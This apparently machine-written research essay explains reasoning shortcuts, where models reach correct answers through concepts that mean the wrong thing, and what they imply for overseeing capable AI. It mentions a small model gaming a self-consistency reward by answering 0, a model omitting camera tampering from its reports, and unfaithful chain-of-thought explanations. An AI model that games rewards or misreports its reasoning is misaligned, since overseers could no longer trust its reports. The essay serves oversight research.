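# Reasoning shortcuts and the oversight of capable AI: correct answers from concepts that mean the wrong thing

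## The claim and the terms it needs

A reasoning shortcut is a machine learning failure in which a model gives correct answers and obeys every rule its designers wrote down, but the intermediate concepts it computes mean the wrong things. Researchers first described it in neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit logical rules. It is an open question whether the same failure threatens the oversight of much more capable systems, including large language models.

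In a small driving model, a neural network determines whether a dashcam image contains a pedestrian and whether it contains a red light. A fixed rule makes the car stop if the network finds either one. When somebody steps into the road, the car correctly stops, but the record of the decision lists a red light that isn't there. The network has learned to report "red light" for pedestrians too. Training didn't correct this because it compared only the action with the right answer, and both findings lead to the same action. Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues (2026) use this as the running example in their survey of the field, *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, and warn that the same network, in an ambulance whose rules let it cross red lights in an emergency, would drive on with people in the road.

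### Concepts and what they stand for

In this literature, a concept is an intermediate variable with a human-readable name, such as "pedestrian", that a model computes or writes on the way to its answer. Grounding is the link between a concept and what it should stand for in the input or the world. A concept is misgrounded if it systematically responds to something other than what it is named for.

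The driving model is a neuro-symbolic predictor: a neural network extracts concepts from the input, and a logical layer infers the label (here, stop or go) from them. People usually label the actions but not the concepts, because annotating every concept is expensive. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato et al., 2023) formally defines a reasoning shortcut as a way of assigning concepts to inputs that reaches the highest possible likelihood on the training set but does not match the true concepts.

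Worries about grounding are much older than this. Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, asked how the symbols in a machine could have meaning of their own, rather than a meaning "parasitic on the meanings in our heads". He compared the machine to someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads only to more symbols. Mollo and Millière point out in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) that he posed the problem for purely symbolic AI and was hopeful about a hybrid of symbols and neural networks.

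A neuro-symbolic predictor is a hybrid of roughly that sort, and its symbols do connect to images, but they can connect to the wrong part of the image. In Harnad's terms, to discriminate is to tell inputs apart, and to identify is to give an input the name of its category, such as calling a horse a horse and not a mule. Marconato and colleagues describe a reasoning shortcut as discriminating well enough for the task without fully identifying. This is a narrower complaint than Harnad's. Oversight requires knowing whether the "red light" symbol switches on for red lights, but it doesn't require settling whether machine symbols have any meaning of their own.

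### What an overseer can check

Outcome supervision rewards or labels only the final answer. In the notation of *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the reward is 1 when a verifier accepts the answer and 0 otherwise. This is easy to apply wherever a verifier exists, but the reward does not identify which step caused the success or failure. Process supervision rewards or labels each intermediate step, so the total reward is the sum of the step scores. In a language model, the steps are usually parts of the chain of thought, the reasoning text the model writes before its answer.

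Uesato and colleagues distinguished errors in the final answer from errors in the reasoning that leads to it in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022). They found that outcome feedback is an efficient way to reduce final-answer errors, but that reducing reasoning errors takes process feedback or something that approximates it. Lightman and colleagues also noted in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) that some solutions reach the correct answer through incorrect reasoning, which a check of the final answer doesn't catch.

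Label-free consistency training uses no correct answers. It fits a model, or a small probe that reads a model's internal state, so that its answers agree with one another. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Burns and colleagues used the fact that the probabilities of a statement and its negation should add up to one. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), Wen, Ankner and colleagues fine-tuned models on labels the models had generated themselves, choosing sets that rarely broke simple logical rules and in which each label was easy to predict from the others.

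Consistency checks are useful when people cannot judge whether a model's answers are correct. A person can see that a chess engine wins its games, but cannot say whether a particular move by an engine far above human strength was the right one. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) therefore looks for contradictions between a model's answers. If a forecasting model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup, it must give Argentina at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. A lower figure proves that one of the two forecasts is wrong, but not which one. The checks also found errors in Leela Chess Zero, a superhuman engine, which sometimes changed its estimate of a player's winning chances by as much as 69% when Fluri and colleagues rotated or mirrored the board. But the absence of contradictions proves very little about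 whether a model's answers are correct.

The pressure to rely on such checks has grown as models have become more capable. In *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) write that as reasoning gets longer and tasks approach or exceed what experts can do, training relies more on automatically checkable answers, agreement between samples and the model's own certainty. They warn that feedback becomes more open to correlated errors and exploitation as it depends less on independent evidence. Research on scalable oversight addresses this problem. According to *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), an oversight method has to stay reliable even when the overseer cannot reproduce the reasoning being assessed.

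A model's answers can all agree and still be wrong. In an experiment from *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, trained on science questions and earned reward whenever its answer matched the majority of its own answers. Late in training, it correctly worked out that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave its final answer as 0. It also gave 0 for the top speed of a wheel. It earned full reward because every sample agreed. Anyone who read a handful of these answers would catch the failure, but a wrong solution is much harder to catch when its answers look right.

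### The argument

The case for worrying about reasoning shortcuts in capable systems has four premises.

1. The check sees only answers, steps, or the consistency of answers with one another.
2. More than one assignment of meanings to the concepts passes the check.
3. The learner can find one of the wrong assignments.
4. The overseer reads the names of the concepts as if they carried the intended meaning.

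It follows that passing the check is no evidence that the concepts mean what their names say.

That conclusion needs a careful reading. Passing does rule some things out: a driving model whose "red light" switched on at random would soon stop at the wrong moments. What the check cannot do is choose among the assignments that pass. Suppose the intended assignment and some rival are both certain to pass. Then the news that a model has passed leaves the odds between them exactly where they stood:

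P(intended | pass) / P(rival | pass) = P(intended) / P(rival)

Any further confidence in the intended meaning has to come from elsewhere, such as labels on the concepts themselves or a reason to think the learner is biased towards that meaning from the start. Pretraining on vast amounts of data may be such a reason.

For logical rules, premise 2 (several meanings pass) can be proved. For example, a model might be trained to add two handwritten digits from images, with only two training examples, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. A model that reads the digits correctly gets both right, but so does one that reads 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4. More sums would expose this misreading. In the driving example, however, no number of scenes would expose the error. Pedestrians and red lights play the same part in the rule, so a model that swaps them gives the correct action for every possible combination.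 *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries of this kind. It also proves that deciding whether a task is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete, so no efficient general method is known.

Premise 3 is about what can happen, which is a much weaker claim than saying it will. Marconato and colleagues name two conditions for a shortcut: the rules must allow correct labels to follow from wrong concepts, and the network must be expressive enough to learn the wrong mapping. They grant that these conditions do not guarantee a shortcut, and that the frequency of shortcuts in real applications is hard to estimate. They also cite many benchmark studies in which predictors trained in the standard way learned shortcuts. So small neuro-symbolic models could realistically learn the rival assignments. If a learner could never reach them,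 the odds above would favour the intended meaning from the outset, and the argument would no longer support its conclusion.

Premise 4 is about what people assume. Marconato and colleagues think researchers and practitioners are likely to assume that names and meanings match, because in ordinary logic programming whoever writes a variable called "left digit" decides what it stands for. A trained network can use the variables meant for the left digit to encode the right digit and still produce the same sum. The temptation is presumably stronger with language models, where the "names" are whole English sentences. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to sort 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought. They estimated that 21.7% of the papers base their methods or safety claims on the text as an account of the model's internal computation.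 Trusting the text to report the computation is slightly different from trusting its words to mean what they appear to mean, but the figure does suggest that many researchers take the text at face value. An overseer who refused to do so would still lack evidence about meaning, but she would know that she lacked it.

### Failures that resemble a misgrounded concept

Reasoning text, or any other explanation, is faithful to the degree that it reflects what produced the answer. When the driving model stops for a pedestrian and its explanation cites a red light, the explanation is faithful because the "red light" variable was on and caused the stop. It is also misgrounded, because a pedestrian turned that variable on.

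An unfaithful explanation fails at a different link, between the text and the computation. Barez and colleagues call an explanation faithful if it identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they work together. They cite a finding that an older model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, added 36 and 59 partly with internal features that work like a lookup table, while its written account described the schoolbook method of carrying digits. The words in that account have their normal meanings but describe a different computation. One can look for this failure by altering a step and seeing whether the answer changes. That test would find nothing wrong in the car's case, because switching "red light" off flips the decision from stop to go, as the explanation implies it should.

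Both failures can occur together. Barez and colleagues imagine a self-driving car whose vision system detects a cyclist, misclassifies the cyclist as a static sign, and then produces text saying there are no obstacles ahead. The text conceals the misclassification, so engineers who trust it will look for the wrong fault.

Misreporting a true belief is a different problem from a reasoning shortcut. "Belief" here means only information that the model's internal state carries and its other computations use. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a model that predicts what cameras will show if people follow a certain plan. Some plans tamper with the cameras so that everything looks fine on screen. The model's internal state may carry information about the tampering that its answers to human questions omit. Training has trouble preventing this because, wherever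 a human viewer is right, a component that honestly translates the internal state gives the same answers as one that predicts what the viewer would conclude. This is the same ambiguity as in premise 2, but in the reporting rather than the concept. The difference matters in practice because when a true belief goes unreported, the correct information is there to extract, whereas a network that has merged pedestrians with red lights may contain no separate variable for pedestrians.

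Most errors are not reasoning shortcuts. A detector that misses pedestrians at night, because its training images all show daylight, makes the car drive on when it should stop. Training on correctly labeled night scenes will penalize this error and tend to remove it. Much the same is true of what machine learning researchers usually call a shortcut, which is reliance on an incidental feature that accompanies the right answer in the training data. The car's confusion between concepts, however, persists even with abundant, noiseless data and complete, correct rules, because fixing it would not raise the training score. The distinction is not perfectly sharp. The digit model trained on only two sums also has a perfect score, and its error counts as a reasoning shortcut even though a better training set would fix it.

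The phrase "reasoning shortcut" has a second use that can mislead. Marconato and colleagues note that researchers on question answering have used it for cases where a model matches keywords in the question instead of combining the two facts that the question requires. In those cases the concepts may be fine and the inference is at fault.

The survey's claims are about neuro-symbolic predictors. Marconato and colleagues list the connection to foundation models, the large pretrained models that include today's language models, as a direction for future research. They leave open whether such models suffer from reasoning shortcuts in the strict sense, and they expect that the theory will first have to be extended. This is because the proofs assume a fixed list of concepts and an inference layer that behaves exactly as the true rule does, and a language model writing free text has neither. The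 closest case they mention is a 2025 finding by Stein and colleagues, who prompted language models to produce both concepts and programs for a task and got badly grounded symbols that still scored well. Even in that case, the ambiguity does not come from a fixed rule. For capable systems, then, the literature on oversight gives good support for premise 1, but premises 2 and 3 need new evidence for each kind of model and each kind of check.

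## A driving model that mistakes pedestrians for red lights

The theory of reasoning shortcuts is most complete for small models like the driving model, which have a fixed rule and concepts that can all be listed. The driving model performs a simplified version of a task based on BDD-OIA, a dataset of dashcam frames from real traffic. The full task has 21 yes-or-no concepts, such as "road clear" and "obstacle", and four actions. In the simplified version, the car only chooses between stopping and going. The neural network, or concept extractor, gives each frame one probability for a pedestrian and one for a red light. The logical layer then applies the rule that the car stops if and only if there is a pedestrian or a red light. As before, only the actions have labels.

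### What the training score measures

Let x be the frame, y the action and K the rule. A concept vector, c, is a complete set of findings, for example "pedestrian, no red light". The network supplies p(c | x), the probability of each set of findings given the frame. The logical layer supplies p(y | c; K), which is 1 if those findings lead to action y under the rule and 0 if they don't. The model's probability for an action adds up all the ways of arriving at it:

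p(y | x; K) = Σ_c p(y | c; K) · p(c | x)

Suppose the network assigns a probability of 0.9 to a red light and 0.2 to a pedestrian, and treats the two as independent. The correct action is "go" only if there is no pedestrian and no red light, which has a probability of 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, so the model gives "stop" a probability of 0.92. If the two numbers were swapped, with 0.9 for the pedestrian and 0.2 for the red light, the probability of "stop" would still be 0.92.

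Training adjusts the network to maximize the log-likelihood, which is the average logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct action. Swapping the two numbers leaves this score unchanged, whatever the frame shows, because the score depends on the total probability the network gives to findings that lead to the correct action, not on how it divides that probability among them.

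The formal definition of a reasoning shortcut in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* builds on this score. Let L(p_θ, D, K) be the log-likelihood of a model with parameters θ on the training set D. Let p_θ(C | X) be the concepts that the model reports for each input, and p*(G | X) the true ones. The model has learned a reasoning shortcut if

L(p_θ, D, K) = max_θ′ L(p_θ′, D, K) and p_θ(C | X) ≢ p*(G | X)

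The first condition separates shortcuts from ordinary mistakes, which lower the score and which training therefore tends to correct.

### Counting the shortcuts

How many such solutions does a task have? The same 2023 paper answers this with a theorem about maps from the true concepts of a scene to the concepts the network reports. If a map, α, sends "pedestrian only" to "red light only", then the network reports a red light and no pedestrian in every scene of that kind. The theorem assumes that the image settles what the true concepts are, and that the concepts settle the action. Let β be the rule, written as a function from concepts to actions. The number of maps that reach the best possible score is then

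Σ_{α ∈ A} 1{ β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in supp(G) }

Here A is the set of maps the network is able to learn, and supp(G) is the set of true concept vectors that occur in the training data. The term in braces is 1 if a map preserves the correct label in every case, and 0 otherwise. The 2026 survey by Marconato and colleagues subtracts 1 from the sum to exclude the intended map, which reports every scene as it is and so always preserves the label. The other maps counted in the sum are shortcuts.

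Two yes-or-no concepts give four kinds of scene, so there are 4⁴ = 256 possible maps from actual scenes to reported scenes. To preserve the label, the network must report an empty road as empty, because no other report leads to "go". It can report each of the other three scenes as any of those three, because they all lead to "stop". That leaves 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 maps, of which one is intended and 26 are shortcuts.

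The number of maps that preserve every label grows very fast. If M concept vectors lead to the same label, and the network can learn any map, that label contributes a factor of M^M. Suppose the network also has to report whether there is a green light, a concept the simplified rule ignores. Two concept vectors now lead to "go" and six to "stop", so 2² × 6⁶ = 186,624 maps preserve every label.

Suppose somebody installs the trained network in an ambulance and adds a rule that in an emergency it stops only for pedestrians. The network was never wrong about when an ordinary car should stop, but 15 of the 27 maps would make the ambulance drive on in at least one kind of scene with a pedestrian in the road. Another 8 always make it stop for pedestrians, but they also label a lone red light as a pedestrian, so the ambulance waits at lights it could cross. Only the remaining 4 give the right action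 in every scene.

Designers could also use the ambulance rule during training. If the model trains on both ordinary and emergency driving, and knows which is which, the same 4 maps are the only ones that pass:

| Scene | Ordinary action | Reports that preserve it | Emergency action | Reports that preserve both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Go | 1 | Go | 1 |
| Red light only | Stop | 3 | Go | 1 |
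| Pedestrian only | Stop | 3 | Stop | 2 |
| Both | Stop | 3 | Stop | 2 |
| Number of maps (product) | | 27 | | 4 |

All 4 maps get pedestrians right. Three are still shortcuts, because they misreport the traffic light when a pedestrian is also in the frame. One of them never reports a red light beside a pedestrian. Training doesn't penalize this error, because the car has to stop for the pedestrian under either rule. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* proves in general that training on several tasks with shared concepts works like joining their rules with "and", so a map has to pass every task to remain possible.

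The theorem counts only maps that always report the same findings for the same kind of scene. A network could also hedge, for example by giving equal probability to "pedestrian only" and "red light only" whenever it sees either. In methods based on probabilistic logic, any mixture of maps that pass also passes, so one shortcut can produce many more, although some networks cannot express every mixture. But if the count of shortcuts is zero, these methods have no mixed shortcuts either, and any model with the best score must have learned the intended concepts, a property called identifiability. According to the survey by Marconato and colleagues, *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) extends this result to any logical layer that becomes less certain of its answer when the network hedges between findings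 with different labels.

### Adding digits

The digit-addition task shows how the right data can remove shortcuts. Suppose again that the only training examples are 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, and that the network reads each handwritten digit separately before a logical layer adds them.

We write r(4) for the digit the network outputs when shown a 4, and so on. The first sum requires r(4) + r(5) = 9, which ten pairs of digits satisfy. The second requires r(3) + r(2) = 5, which six pairs satisfy. The network can combine any of the ten with any of the six, so there are 60 readings, and 59 of them are shortcuts.

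Adding 2 + 4 = 6 to the training set links the two pairs. Whatever the network reads for a 2 now determines the rest:

r(3) = 5 − r(2), r(4) = 6 − r(2), r(5) = 3 + r(2)

Since r(2) can be any whole number from 0 to 5, 6 readings are left. One of them maps 2 to 3, 3 to 2, 4 to 3 and 5 to 6, and gets all three sums right. A fourth example, 2 + 2 = 4, forces r(2) to be 2, which leaves only the intended reading.

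The number of readings that survive depends on which sums the training set contains. A million more handwritten copies of the first two sums would leave all 60 readings in place. Even a new sum may not help. If the fourth example had been 5 + 3 = 8, all 6 readings would have survived, because whenever the network reads 5 too high, it reads 3 too low by the same amount. The sum 2 + 2 does help, because an error in reading 2 is added twice and nothing cancels it.

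Another idea is to have the model predict products as well as sums. With the original two pairs of digits, this leaves four possible readings, although Marconato and colleagues write that it leaves only the intended one. Neither addition nor multiplication depends on the order of the numbers, so a network that swaps 4 with 5, or 3 with 2, still gets every sum and product right. The idea can work well with other pairs, though. In a 2023 experiment on three pairs of digits, models that learned only to add read practically no digits correctly, while models that learned to add and multiply read nearly all of them correctly.

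### Four causes

The driving model's count of 27 rests on the assumption that every kind of scene already occurs in the training data, so more frames cannot lower it. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* tested how far this problem goes with a parity task, which asks whether the number of ones among three bits is odd or even. The network received the three true bits directly and only had to pass them on to a logical layer, which computed the parity. The training set contained all eight combinations of bits.

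The experiment covered three common neuro-symbolic methods. DeepProbLog uses the probability formula given earlier, the Semantic Loss penalizes a network when its concepts and labels break the rules, and Logic Tensor Networks replace true and false with degrees of truth. For each method, models were trained until 30 had a likelihood of at least 0.95. All of these models had learned a shortcut. Each network received the correct concept values as input but passed on different ones, which could still give the right label because many bit patterns have the same parity.

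A designer could change four things in the counting formula: the rules, the data coverage, the training objective and the network architecture.

Whether a model can confuse concepts and still get its labels right depends mostly on the rules that connect them. Suppose a label is computed from two bits as 2C₁ + C₂. Each combination of bits gives a different label, so a model that gets every label right must also get the concepts right. If the label is "C₁ or C₂" instead, three combinations share a label and the model can confuse them. A designer can sometimes add a rule that distinguishes them. In the driving task, a rule that red and green lights are never on together would make it harder to report a pedestrian as a red light in scenes with a green light. But this isn't always possible, since adding a constraint to the rule for addition, for example, would make it a different operation.

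As in the digit-sum example, when some combinations of concepts are missing from the data, a map has to give the right answer for fewer combinations.

Changing the objective means rewarding the model for something besides correct labels. One option is to have the model reconstruct the input image from its concepts. If it reports both 2 and 5 as "4", the concept doesn't determine which shape to draw, so this objective penalizes the confusion. It doesn't penalize a network that calls every 2 a "5" and every 5 a "2", because the concepts still contain the information needed to draw each digit. Reconstruction is also hard for real street scenes, where a pedestrian is a small part of a complicated image. Adding labels for the concepts themselves changes the objective more directly, but these labels are expensive to collect.

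Architecture determines which maps the network can learn. A network that processes two digits together can swap their labels without changing the sum. In the 2023 addition experiment with all 100 digit pairs in the training set, between 82.9% and 100% of the models learned shortcuts, depending on the method. When the researchers changed the architecture so that the network processed each digit separately, the figure dropped to zero for both addition and the parity task.

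A theorem by Wang and colleagues (2023), which Marconato and colleagues explain in their survey, shows why this works for addition. A network that reads every object in the same way will read them correctly, given enough data and few enough label errors, if no two rows of identical objects share a label. Addition meets this condition because 0 + 0, 1 + 1, 2 + 2 and so on all have different sums. Two-bit parity does not, because 0 and 0 have the same parity as 1 and 1, so a network that reads every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0 makes no mistakes even though it reads each bit separately. In the driving task, the difficulty is more practical, because somebody or something first has to find the separate objects in the frame.

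### Swapped and collapsed concepts

Some shortcuts are much easier to repair than others. If a network reports every pedestrian as a red light and every red light as a pedestrian, it has swapped the two concepts but still distinguishes them. A few labeled images would be enough to discover the swap and correct the names. If it reports both as "red light", it has collapsed them into one concept, and renaming can't fix this because the output no longer shows which are pedestrians and which are red lights.

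Exchanging the two concepts' names repairs only one of the 26 driving shortcuts, the clean swap. Another 21 give the same report for at least two kinds of scene. The remaining 4 give each of the four kinds of scene its own report, but renaming the concepts cannot correct them. For example, the network might report a lone pedestrian as "pedestrian and red light", and a pedestrian at a red light as "pedestrian only". One could still decode these reports with a table that matches each whole report to a scene, but not by translating each concept separately.

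Swaps can also go unnoticed for a long time because they do little harm in the original task. Marconato and colleagues describe an experiment in which an agent has to collect a pickaxe and a gem, in either order, before it goes through a door. The agent can learn to call the pickaxe a gem and the gem a pickaxe without losing any reward. The swap becomes a problem if a later task requires only one of them.

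Checks for collapse do not detect swaps. Rsbench, a benchmark suite for reasoning shortcuts, measures collapse using the share of possible concept vectors that a model never outputs. A driving model that outputs "red light only" for all three stopping scenes uses two of the four vectors, so it scores 0.5. A model that cleanly swaps the two concepts uses all four and scores 0, the same as a perfect model.

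### Correct labels and wrong concepts in trained models

A model can score far higher on labels than on concepts. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* reports an experiment in which models learned addition from 16 of the 100 possible pairs of digits, 8 with two even digits and 8 with two odd ones. With only these pairs, a model can swap the meanings of even and odd digits and still get every training sum right. The researchers measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of a model's reports that are correct with the share of true cases it finds, on a scale from 0 to 100.

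| Task | Method | Label F1 | Concept F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, 16 pairs | DeepProbLog | 85.1 | 0.1 |
| Addition, 16 pairs | Semantic Loss | 99.3 | 0.2 |
| Addition, 16 pairs | Logic Tensor Networks | 98.1 | 0.3 |
| BDD-OIA, full task | DeepProbLog | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| BDD-OIA, full task | DeepProbLog with concept labels | 68.2 | 60.5 |

These addition models read each digit separately. That design removed all shortcuts when the data was complete, but it was not enough here. The researchers tried several other remedies, but none was enough by itself for any of the three methods. A combination that included some concept labels raised the concept score above 95 for DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks, but only to 47.2 for the Semantic Loss.

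The model trained only on actions had a concept score of 39.4, partly because some of the 21 concepts are hard to recognize in a dashcam frame. Even with concept labels, the model reached only 60.5. The difference between the two scores, about 21 points, is a better indication of what went wrong when the model learned from actions alone. That model doesn't strictly meet the definition of a shortcut, because its label score of 71.4 is far from the best possible, but it shows the same pattern. For some actions, its concepts collapsed, and the network output a single concept vector for all the different scenes that called for that action. The model with better concepts chose actions slightly less well, so a developer who looked only at the actions would have picked the model with the worse concepts.

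The theorem counts the solutions with the best score but doesn't predict which one training will find, so a model won't necessarily learn a shortcut when one exists. In the driving example, 26 of the 27 maps are shortcuts, but this doesn't mean a model has a 96% chance of learning one. The theory generally assumes a network that can learn any map, whereas real networks and training methods make some maps easier to learn than others. In the experiment with all 100 pairs of digits, about 17% of the successful Semantic Loss models avoided shortcuts even without the special architecture, although the labels didn't require them to.

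A shortcut also leaves label accuracy and rule compliance intact. The wrong concepts do no damage if the car only has to stop when it should, under the same rule and in the kinds of scenes it trained on. They matter when people rely on them for something else, such as handling the ambulance case or explaining why the car stopped.

Formal verification is another such use. Engineers might try to prove that the car always stops for pedestrians. They need a mathematical definition of "pedestrian", and the obvious choice is the network's own output. Suppose the network labels every pedestrian as a red light. The statement "whenever the network outputs 'pedestrian', the car stops" is then true because the network never outputs "pedestrian". A verifier can prove the statement, but the proof doesn't show that the car stops for people in the road. In the ambulance, the statement would still hold while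 the vehicle drove towards pedestrians.

Without concept labels, a developer can still look for signs of reasoning shortcuts, for instance by training several models and seeing where their concepts differ. The developer can also examine the rules before training any model.

### Symmetries in the rules

*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* traces shortcuts to symmetries like the one between pedestrians and red lights. It treats the search for shortcuts as a puzzle in which each output of the network needs a meaning and the rules restrict how meanings can be combined. The goal is to find out whether exactly one assignment of meanings satisfies the rules.

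In a small example, a network has four outputs that should mean 0, 1, 2 and 3. The rules require the first and last to add up to 3, and the middle two to do the same. Even if every output must have a different meaning, there are 8 solutions. The first output can mean any of the four digits, which determines the last one, and the middle two can take the remaining digits in either order. No rule connects the two pairs, so fixing the meaning of one output still leaves 2 solutions. Fixing an output in the other pair as well leaves only the intended solution.

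This suggests a simple test, which is to exchange two of the meanings in a solution and see whether the result still obeys the rules. If it does, the task fails the test and has a shortcut. The paper proves that every shortcut-free task passes, provided that each output has its own meaning. But some tasks pass and have shortcuts anyway. For example, suppose three outputs should mean 0, 1 and 2, and the rules are that each output is one more than the output before it, counting in a circle so that 0 comes after 2. Exchanging any two meanings breaks a rule, but moving all three around the circle doesn't, so (1, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 1) work just as well as (0, 1, 2). The rules connect every output to the others in this example, so connections alone don't prevent shortcuts.

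The driving model with the ambulance rule passes the swap test in much the same way. That rule mentions pedestrians but not red lights, so the two names are no longer interchangeable. Three shortcuts remain, however, because the network can misreport the light whenever a pedestrian is present. The paper's theorems would not cover all three, since they concern solutions that keep every meaning distinct, and two of the shortcuts treat different scenes as the same.

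For larger tasks, a computer has to do the search. The researchers wrote an algorithm that either finds alternative solutions or proves that there are none, and tried it on eight tasks from rsbench. When they required every output to have a different meaning, two of the eight tasks had no shortcuts. For the full BDD-OIA task, the search reached its limit of 10,000 alternatives in about half a second. This number is a poor guide to how many shortcuts the real dataset allows, because the researchers represented the dataset with only a handful of artificial examples, and more examples could only reduce the count.

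They also tested a repair procedure that finds a shortcut, rules it out by fixing the meaning of one output, and repeats. Most of the digit tasks needed one fixed meaning, but BDD-OIA needed 21, one for each of the network's outputs, so the procedure had to specify the meaning of every concept. On a related synthetic driving task, the procedure failed. Choosing the smallest possible set of repairs is NP-hard in general, and counting the shortcuts exactly is #P-complete, or as hard as counting the solutions of an arbitrary logical formula. Rsbench therefore includes a tool that estimates the number of shortcuts.

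### When the model learns the rules too

So far the rule has been fixed and correct. Many models have to learn the rule from data along with the concepts, so they can go wrong in more ways. Bortolotti and colleagues extended the theory to such models. In a joint reasoning shortcut, the concepts, the rule or both are wrong, but together they still produce the correct labels.

For example, a model might have to predict whether the sum of two digits is odd (1) or even (0). Its training data contains pairs of two even digits, pairs of two odd digits, and pairs with an odd digit followed by an even one. Suppose the model learns to read every even digit as 0 and every odd digit as 1, and then to subtract the second from the first. It gets every training example right, but it answers −1 when shown an even digit followed by an odd one, a combination missing from its training data. The correct answer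 is 1. A model with the correct rule built in rather than learned would give that answer even if it badly misread the digits, as long as it still read odd digits as odd and even digits as even.

In the driving task, 27 maps produce the correct action in every scene when the rule is fixed. If the model can also learn any rule that turns its two concepts into an action, 216 combinations of a map and a rule do so. Eight of these are harmless because they are the intended solution under different names, while the other 208 differ from it in more than names. In a harmless case, the first concept might mean "no pedestrian" instead of "pedestrian", with the rule adjusted to match. A person could notice the swap from a few labeled images and rename the concept.

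Remedies that work when the rules are fixed are less reliable when the model must also learn the rules. Marconato and colleagues point out that labelling the concepts can make them accurate but does not guarantee that the model learns the right rule. In experiments, Bortolotti and colleagues found that existing methods often failed to recover both the intended concepts and the intended rule, even with several remedies combined. Joint shortcuts are the closer comparison for a language model, because it learns its concepts and its ways of drawing conclusions from the same training.

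## A leaf classifier and the effect of pretraining on meaning

The shortcut theorems describe networks that learn their concepts only from labels on the final answer. If those labels don't distinguish pedestrians from red lights, nothing else in their training does. A large language model, by contrast, has already been trained on a vast number of sentences that mention "red light" in connection with junctions, fines and cameras. A vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, has also been trained on captions containing the phrase. A model that used "red light" to mean pedestrians would have predicted this material badly. A pretrained model's words therefore seem to have their meanings before anyone trains it to drive, and this is the most serious objection to applying the theory of reasoning shortcuts to such models.

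Marconato and colleagues raise a version of the objection, since they expect pretraining to work partly like concept labels and partly like training on many tasks at once, which are two of the more effective remedies for shortcuts. In the driving example, captions that always said whether a pedestrian was present would reduce the number of maps that preserve every action from 27 to 4. If the captions also always said whether there was a red light, only the intended map would remain.

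Real captions are less thorough. People seldom mention the traffic light behind a friend in a photograph, and almost nobody writes that a picture contains no pedestrians. The survey therefore claims only that elementary concepts such as color and shape probably have to stay separate for a model to match huge numbers of images with captions, and that the quality of other concepts will depend on the domain. So pretraining should favor the intended meaning most strongly for things people describe often and in many contexts, and less strongly for something like the edge of a leaf.

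### A trained system and a prompted one

Stein, Velingker and colleagues (2025), in *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models*, compared concepts, which they call "symbols", learned from answers with symbols supplied by pretraining. Scallop, a neuro-symbolic system like the driving model, learns its symbols from labels on the answers alone, with a fixed program in place of the driving rule. In the alternative, a foundation model names the symbols from a prompt with a few examples, without further training, and a program again computes the answer from them.

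One of the five tasks is to identify a plant species from a photograph of a leaf. The program is a decision tree from a plant database, and it uses the leaf's margin, shape and texture. The margin can be "entire" (smooth) or "serrulate" (finely toothed), among other types. The dataset gives the species of each leaf but none of these properties.

| Task | Scallop accuracy | Gemini 2.0 Flash accuracy | Scallop's symbols correct, where it was right and Gemini wrong |
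|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of five handwritten digits | 97.5% | 81.5% | not reported |
| Handwritten arithmetic | 96.6% | 71.0% | not reported |
| Family relationships in a text (CLUTRR) | 40.0% | 76.0% | 0% |
| Plant species from a leaf | 81.1% | 40.5% | 16% |
| Questions about pictured objects (CLEVR) | 75.0% | 76.5% | 14% |

Scallop identified leaves twice as accurately as Gemini, so an overseer who saw only the answers would choose it. But when Stein and colleagues examined the cases where Scallop was right and Gemini was wrong, they found that most of Scallop's symbols didn't match the input, which they call "symbol hallucination". For example, one leaf appears to have a smooth edge, and Gemini labels it that way. Scallop labels the edge as finely toothed, although the teeth are hard to see in the photograph, and the decision tree then outputs the right species.

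Another photograph shows a folded leaf. Gemini labels it oblong, which is how it looks, and Scallop labels it elliptical, which is correct for the species. This may be because Scallop's networks recognize something close to the species and then output whatever properties lead the tree to it. "Elliptical" would then mean roughly "from a species that the database lists as elliptical". The label would be true of the plant but would give little information about the leaf in the picture, and it would not help with a species the system had never seen.

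Slight noise in the images also hurt Scallop, the trained approach, more than the prompted approach. Scallop's accuracy fell by 21 points on handwritten arithmetic and 11 on leaves, while the prompted approach's fell by 6 on each. Stein and colleagues conclude that the trained networks had memorized peculiarities of their datasets.

### How much the leaf result proves

Because the leaf dataset has no labels for margin, shape or texture, the 16% figure depends on human ratings. Stein and colleagues hired ten people online and asked each 45 questions, 15 per property. Every question was about a leaf that only Scallop had classified correctly and a property on which the two systems disagreed. By these ratings, Scallop was wrong about 58.8% of the margins, 60.0% of the shapes and 46.7% of the textures.

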